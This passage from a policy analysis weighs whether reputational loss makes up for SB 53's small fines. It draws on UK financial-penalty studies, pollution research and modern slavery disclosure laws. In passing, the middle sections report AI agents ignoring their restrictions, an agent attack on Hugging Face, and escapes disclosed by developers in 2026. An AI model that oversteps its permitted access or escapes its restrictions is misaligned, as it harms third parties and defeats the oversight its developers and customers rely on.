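| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | None |
| All cases | 40 | −1.68% | 0.27% | 1.41% |

Fines averaged 0.15% of market value. The reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation combined. In 2009 The Times had called the regulator's fines "a footling expense, just another cost of doing business", which was true, but the announcements cost companies far more. The size of the fine also did not predict the size of the reputational loss, as defenders of low-penalty laws would hope.

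### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

All of the measurable loss came from cases that harmed customers or investors, such as banks selling people unsuitable mortgage products. Companies lost nothing detectable when they harmed people who didn't do business with them, for example through weak checks on money laundering or trades that distorted the market. Fines were somewhat larger in those cases, so leniency by the regulator doesn't explain the difference.

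Customers who learn that their bank cheats people who bank there have a reason to take their money elsewhere, but if they learn only that it did not check for money laundering, they can still expect good service.

Fourteen cases can't establish that the loss is zero, however, because the margin of error allows for a loss of about 2%. Half of the cases were failures to report transactions properly, which few people outside finance would have found shocking. When the researchers restore almost all the cases they had dropped, the loss in the customer and investor cases shrinks to 1.32% and is no longer clearly different from zero.

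Research on pollution supports the distinction with many more cases. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost significant market value when news of a violation came out, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the researchers used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with data on fines for 148 of them. Share prices fell by 1.69% on average when the first report was of an allegation. The loss left over for reputation, after accounting for legal penalties, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, the same researchers' earlier work had attributed over 90% of the cost of committing fraud to lost reputation.

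Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, got the same result, and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either. This makes it more likely that the fall in share prices after the first toxic release figures came out reflected expected legal costs.

In the studies of workplaces and mines, the people in danger were employees, who deal with the company every day and can make trouble for it. These studies therefore don't show that publicity protects people with no connection to the company.

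The pollution result is discouraging for a low-penalty law. If the market loss from harming outsiders is about as large as the legal penalty, a tiny fine brings only a tiny market loss, so publicity does not make up for the weak penalty. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded that penalties should be "much greater" for harm to third parties. SB 53 instead sets a small fine for violations whose worst consequences would fall on the public.

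### What a frontier developer might lose

If a hypothetical developer worth $500 billion broke SB 53 and investors reacted as they did in the British cases that harmed customers or investors, its reputational loss would be about $11.6 billion. If they reacted as they did to environmental violations, the loss would be around the size of the legal penalty, about $1 million. The deterrence comparison in the first section assumed a loss of $500 million, which is between the two, but these studies don't show where in that range a real case would fall. The higher figure is probably too high for a company this large, because Armour and colleagues found that bigger companies lost a smaller share of their value.

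The harm publicity does to a developer depends largely on whether the violation makes customers doubt its products. A business that uses a developer's models has little reason to care if a transparency report is late, but it may worry if the developer's agents ignore their restrictions, because they might do the same inside its own network. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outside company, but it was also evidence of how reliable OpenAI's agents were. A failure that lets a stranger get help with a biological weapon is more like pollution, because it could harm outsiders while the model works perfectly well for other users.

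The pattern might also not hold after a large enough disaster. Johnson cites research on BP's huge 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, in which 11 workers died. BP's sales and profit margins fell significantly in the following weeks, even though the fuel at its gas stations hadn't changed. An AI catastrophe that killed 50 people would probably get at least as much attention.

A penalty that comes only after a disaster is a poor substitute for one that comes when a company skips a test. Executives may think a disaster is unlikely, or expect to leave before it happens. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if a catastrophe did $2 trillion of damage, the owners of a $500 billion company would bear at most a quarter of it.

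### Founders who can outvote shareholders

Investor pressure also depends on whether investors have any power. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 with five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public shareholders get one vote per share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that seven people, including Dario Amodei, will hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share. A separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

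Anthropic's public shareholders could not replace the board, even if the company broke its safety framework and all of them objected. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure.

Founder control could easily be good for safety. Investors may push a company to take fewer risks after a scandal, but most of the time they want growth, and a founder who can ignore them is freer to delay a model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic presumably doesn't expect investors to reward that willingness. Founder control makes the company's conduct depend more on what its founders want,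 so a law that works by frightening shareholders will affect that conduct less, for better or worse.

The trust could be a check on the founders, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule it if the employees support them. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Founders with a majority of the votes still have reasons to care about the share price, because they and many of their staff own a lot of stock and the company may need to sell more. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has $131 billion on hand but roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If it wanted to raise $50 billion after a scandal had cut its share price by 2.31%, the average reputational loss in the British cases that harmed customers or investors, it would have to issue about 2.4% more shares than it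 would have before the scandal. This would cost existing owners about $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine. That is a real incentive to avoid a scandal, though a company this large might accept the cost to release a model a month earlier.

The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions. Mowshowitz says it is already profitable. If the newspaper is right, investors have more influence, because Anthropic will have to keep persuading them to fund it.

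### Customers, staff and officials

People who expect publicity to work can reply that the pressure comes from groups other than shareholders. Business customers can cancel contracts, researchers can resign and officials can open investigations, no matter who controls the shareholder votes.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a share price should already include these reactions. If investors had expected customers to abandon companies that polluted, the drop in share value after environmental violations would have been larger than the legal penalties. Either outsiders mostly did not react or investors failed to predict that they would. Investors seem to have overlooked public mine-safety records, but they are unlikely to have missed a large loss of customers for decades.

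Frontier AI may be different because experienced researchers are hard to replace and can move to a competitor, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. Many also care about safety. But workers in factories and on building sites were protecting themselves, while a researcher who resigns over a catastrophic risk gives up pay and stock mainly for other people's benefit. A researcher who moves to a rival with similar practices also punishes the first company without making anyone safer.

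Business customers have a more direct interest in safety, since they could be liable for what an agent does on their behalf. They can switch developers after a safety failure only if another developer's model is about as good and looks safer. After July 2026 it was hard to find one that looked safer, because Anthropic and Meta had disclosed escapes of their own, so customers had less reason to punish any one developer.

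The financial evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret. Forlini reported losses in the millions after the attack on Hugging Face, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter, when the company disclosed its own incident, but he thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth. Growth that fast can slow for many reasons, and nothing in the figures connects the slowdown to safety.

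Officials reacted much more visibly, with the letter from fifteen attorneys general, the FTC's subpoenas and California's lawsuit. Unlike customers, they have a duty to act for people who never bought anything from the company, which makes them the most natural audience for information about catastrophic risk. If they have a stronger law to use, they can cost a developer far more than SB 53's fine.

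## Modern slavery statements

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies to publish a yearly statement about forced labor and trafficking in their operations and supply chains. It applies to companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of £36 million or more, according to the Home Office's *Transparency in supply chains*. The rule is meant to protect workers who may be several suppliers removed from the company and so have little power over it. Ministers have been able to enforce Section 54 in court since 2015 but have never done so. It resembles SB 53 more closely than the pollution rules do, because companies describe their precautions in their own words.

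### What a company has to publish

In its statement under the Modern Slavery Act 2015, a company must either describe the steps it took that year or say that it took none. The act lists six subjects that a statement "may" cover, including the company's policies, its risks, its checks on suppliers and how well its efforts worked. According to the act's official notes, a company doesn't have to do anything beyond preparing the statement.

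The firm requirements are mostly procedural. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it prominently from its homepage. A company can therefore comply by publishing a properly signed statement that it took no steps, and can fail to comply despite an excellent anti-slavery program if the signature is missing.

The act sets no fine. The government can ask the High Court to order a company to comply, and a company that defied the order could face an unlimited fine, according to UNODC's *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*. But the law firm Watson Farley & Williams, writing about a 2026 bill to amend the act, says the government has never used this power. Even if it had, a company could have satisfied the court by publishing a statement that it had taken no steps against slavery.

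Hsin and Pietropaoli explain in *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act* that lawmakers expressly intended modern slavery statements to let consumers and campaign groups hold big businesses to account.

### How many companies complied

Separate compliance figures cover publishing a statement, meeting the formal requirements and describing real action, and they have different denominators. Most come from the independent review that the government commissioned, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK govt. publishes independent review of Modern Slavery Act* (2019), or from the Resource Centre itself, a campaigning organization that ran the only public collection of statements until 2020. The Resource Centre's five-year assessment is *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021), with the details in a full report, *Modern Slavery Act* (2021). The trade publication Just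 Style reports an earlier count by the Resource Centre.

| What companies did | Result | Out of | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a statement | About half | 11,000 to 18,000 companies covered by the law | 2018, Resource Centre, in Just Style |
| Published a statement | About 60% | Eligible companies, by estimate | 2019, independent review |
| Met all three formal requirements | 19%, then 30% | Companies that reported | 2018 and 2020, Resource Centre |
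| Described real action | Average score of 31 out of 100 | The FTSE 100, a list of the largest companies on the London stock exchange | 2018, Resource Centre |

The first two rows are too rough to show a trend because nobody knew to within several thousand how many companies the law covered. The Resource Centre still put non-compliance at 40% in 2021, but it seems to have taken that figure from the 2019 review. The improvement in formal compliance is better evidence of change, though it started from a very low level. If 60% of companies published a statement and 30% of those met the formal requirements, only about 18% of covered companies fully complied with the law.

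The government opened its own registry after the Resource Centre's, and the government's held more than 16,200 statements by December 2024, according to the Home Office's *Government response to House of Lords Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee report* (2024). That total can't be turned into a compliance rate, because companies post statements there voluntarily and one statement can cover several companies. The Lords committee had asked for a public dashboard showing the number of statements from organizations in scope, and the Home Office replied that it was developing a dashboard.

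The committee concluded in October 2024 that the act was "too limited to have a significant practical impact", according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *A critical reassessment of the Modern Slavery Act*. It found the statements so inconsistent that they obscured the information section 54 was meant to reveal.

The Resource Centre scored the FTSE 100 companies on 54 indicators of the steps a company should take. Marks & Spencer scored 78, so a large retailer could do much better than 31. Fewer than half of the companies gave any information about which places, commodities or workers in their supply chains were at risk. They did worst on the effectiveness of their efforts, with an average of 17%. About three-quarters said they had a channel for complaints, but none reported receiving a complaint related to modern slavery. Given the size of these companies, either workers probably weren't using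 the channels or companies weren't disclosing what came through them.

### The case that directors paid attention

Section 54 could have worked even if nobody outside the companies read the statements. Before 2015, a company's directors could have gone years without discussing forced labor. The act brought the subject to them once a year and required one of them to sign the statement. A director who has to sign a statement about suppliers may ask the purchasing department what evidence supports it, and the department may then ask the suppliers.

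Several observers with different sympathies think something like this happened. *Reading Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 socio-legally* calls the section "a breakthrough in raising awareness", despite its light enforcement. Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* says the act focused managers' attention on the issue at first, though reporting later became more about compliance. Even the Resource Centre, which judged the act a failure, accepts that it encouraged a group of leading companies and investors to do more.

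The compliance figures suggest this attention did not spread far. In an early count that Just Style reported while Theresa May was prime minister, 65% of published statements did not explicitly record the board's approval, and 30% lacked a director's signature. Some boards probably discussed modern slavery even though their statements didn't mention it. But the approval and the signature were the two steps meant to produce this attention, and many companies apparently skipped them or considered them too unimportant to record.

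It is even harder to show that attention changed what companies did. The Resource Centre found no significant improvement in the policies, practice or performance of the vast majority of companies, but it judged from their statements, and a company may do more than it writes down. A much better test would be to compare companies just above and just below £36 million in turnover, similar to the comparison researchers made of water suppliers. But there is no reliable measure of forced labor in supply chains, which this test would need.

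Counts of victims can't show whether the statements reduce slavery. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *The Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026) reports that the authorities identified 23,411 potential victims in the UK in 2025. A rise in that number could mean more slavery or better detection, and the count leaves out workers at foreign suppliers. In Parallel Parliament's *Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee Report Debate* (2025), a member recalled that Sir Bernard Silverman, a former chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, had told the Lords committee that there are many ways to measure these crimes and that none is inherently reliable.

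In 2020 the investment manager Rathbones led a group of investors that challenged 22 large listed companies over statements that didn't meet the requirements of section 54, and warned that it might vote against their annual reports. By the end of the year 20 of them had complied. This is good evidence that outsiders can enforce a disclosure duty that the state neglects, at least when they own shares and the breach is easy to check. But the investors only secured compliant statements, and nobody has shown that the companies' suppliers treated workers any better.

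US trade law lets officials stop goods at the border if they suspect that forced labor produced them. The Resource Centre credits these import bans with quickly getting suppliers to repay workers millions of dollars in recruitment fees. It was campaigning for Britain to adopt similar bans, so it had a reason to pick a favorable example. Still, the repayments are a far more concrete result than any it could find for section 54, and the suppliers paid because they were losing access to a market.

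### Why the statements are hard to use

Unlike the reports on toxic releases, modern slavery statements have no common measure. To compare companies, the Resource Centre had to create its own indicators and have people read the statements. It could only do a word search across its whole collection. It found "trade union" in 792 of more than 16,000 statements, or about 5%, but it didn't check the context, so the count could include companies that said their suppliers' workers had no trade union.

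The act also does not require anyone to verify a statement. The director who signs it works for the company, and no regulator visits the suppliers. Many companies relied on audits of working conditions, which the Resource Centre considers inadequate for finding serious abuse, so a company can publish an inaccurate statement without knowing it.

The worst problem is that a careful company can look worse than a careless one. Suppose two clothing companies buy from the same factories. The first interviews 2,000 workers in private and finds 12 who are working off illegal debts. The second sends the factories a questionnaire and finds none. If both report honestly, journalists will write about the first. Its lawyers have probably warned it about this risk, which is the cost labeled e in the deterrence comparison. The same problem applies to safety incidents at AI developers, because a developer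 with better monitoring will find more cases of models escaping their restrictions.

An expert could tell the two companies apart by checking how each one looked for abuse, but only if their statements describe their methods, which the act doesn't require. According to the Resource Centre, the facilities company Aramark met the legal requirements even though it wrote mostly in general terms about an auditing platform it used.

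The Home Office counted an average of 22,500 public searches a month of its registry of statements, or between one and two for each statement. The count doesn't show who searched or whether they did anything afterwards. The companies that most needed watching may also have had the least to fear from readers. Just Style noted that companies that published no statement often did not sell to consumers or were otherwise protected from reputational damage.

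### Australia's stricter version

Australia passed its own Modern Slavery Act in 2018 for companies with annual revenue of at least A$100 million. The Act specified what statements had to cover and set up a government register from the start. British reviewers thought it went much further than section 54, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*. But the Australian Act had no fines either. The minister could ask a company to explain a missing statement, and could name the company if it failed to respond properly.

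John McMillan reviewed the act's first three years for the Australian government, which published his review in May 2023. He found no hard evidence that the act had yet brought meaningful change for people living in modern slavery, though three years, much of them during a pandemic, is a short time to expect any. He recommended penalties for companies that fail to report or knowingly give false information, and a duty to have a system for checking suppliers. In December 2024 the government agreed in principle to penalties, and it consulted on them in 2025.

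Australia had already fixed some of the faults that critics blamed for Britain's poor results. It requires statements to cover set topics and keeps them in a central register, which makes them easier to find and compare. Even with these changes, the reviewer evidently wasn't convinced that publicity would be enough.

### Adding a penalty

In 2019, the British reviewers recommended stronger sanctions, mandatory topics and an end to the "no steps" option. The government accepted most of the recommendations from that review and the later Lords report. By the summer of 2026, it had carried out only those that needed no legislation, according to BIICL's *Strengthening transparency in supply chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*. It had put off fines until it created a single body to enforce labor rules, and in January 2021 it promised them again in response to abuses in Xinjiang.

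The bill the government finally introduced on 30 June 2026 would impose fines on companies that fail in their duties without a reasonable excuse. Quinn Emanuel's *Amendments to the Modern Slavery Act 2015* gives the maximum as £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, and notes that the government could publish information about the companies it fines. The bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

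For a company with a turnover of £36 million, the maximum would be almost 3% of turnover. Above £100 million, the maximum would be 1% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of £10 billion could owe £100 million, and the law would no longer be a low-penalty one. OpenAI has revenue of more than $40 billion, so its maximum under the same formula would be above $400 million, more than 400 times the maximum under SB 53.

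Fines of this size should work well on companies that publish no statement. A statement is cheap to write, but so far companies have faced no legal risk for skipping it. If a statement cost £10,000 (an invented figure), even a 2% chance of a £1 million fine would make it worth writing. But companies would believe in that chance only if the government imposed some fines, and it has not sought a court order in eleven years.

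The fine would do less to improve bad statements. Companies would have to describe their risk assessments and supplier checks, so leaving these out would become a breach. But the penalty is for failing to report properly, and a company that finds forced labor would still have reason to describe it vaguely. The bill would also still let a company say it has taken no steps, as long as it gives reasons. Tom Stocker, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *New rules on modern slavery signal shift to mandatory prevention*, said that a company could in theory comply by writing "we were too busy".

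The main argument against a penalty is that it adds to the burden on business and may lead companies to publish longer statements written by lawyers, when they might have been franker without the threat. Experience does not support the claim about frankness, because most companies wrote very little during the decade when they could write what they liked without being fined.

The government now seems to doubt that better reporting would be enough. *Responsible Business Conduct* (Reynolds, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the business secretary on 4 November, describes Britain's framework on forced labor as "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". Reynolds plans to require companies with a turnover above £350 million to identify and address abuses in their supply chains. A regulator could order goods made with forced labor off the market if the company had not made the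 required checks.

Section 54 may have helped bring this about by giving critics thousands of poor statements to cite. If so, it took more than ten years, and in the meantime ministers could answer demands for action by promising to improve the statements. Reynolds says the government will introduce the new measures "as soon as parliamentary time allows". By early 2021 previous governments had promised to strengthen section 54 on much the same terms, and the bill to do so took another five years to appear.
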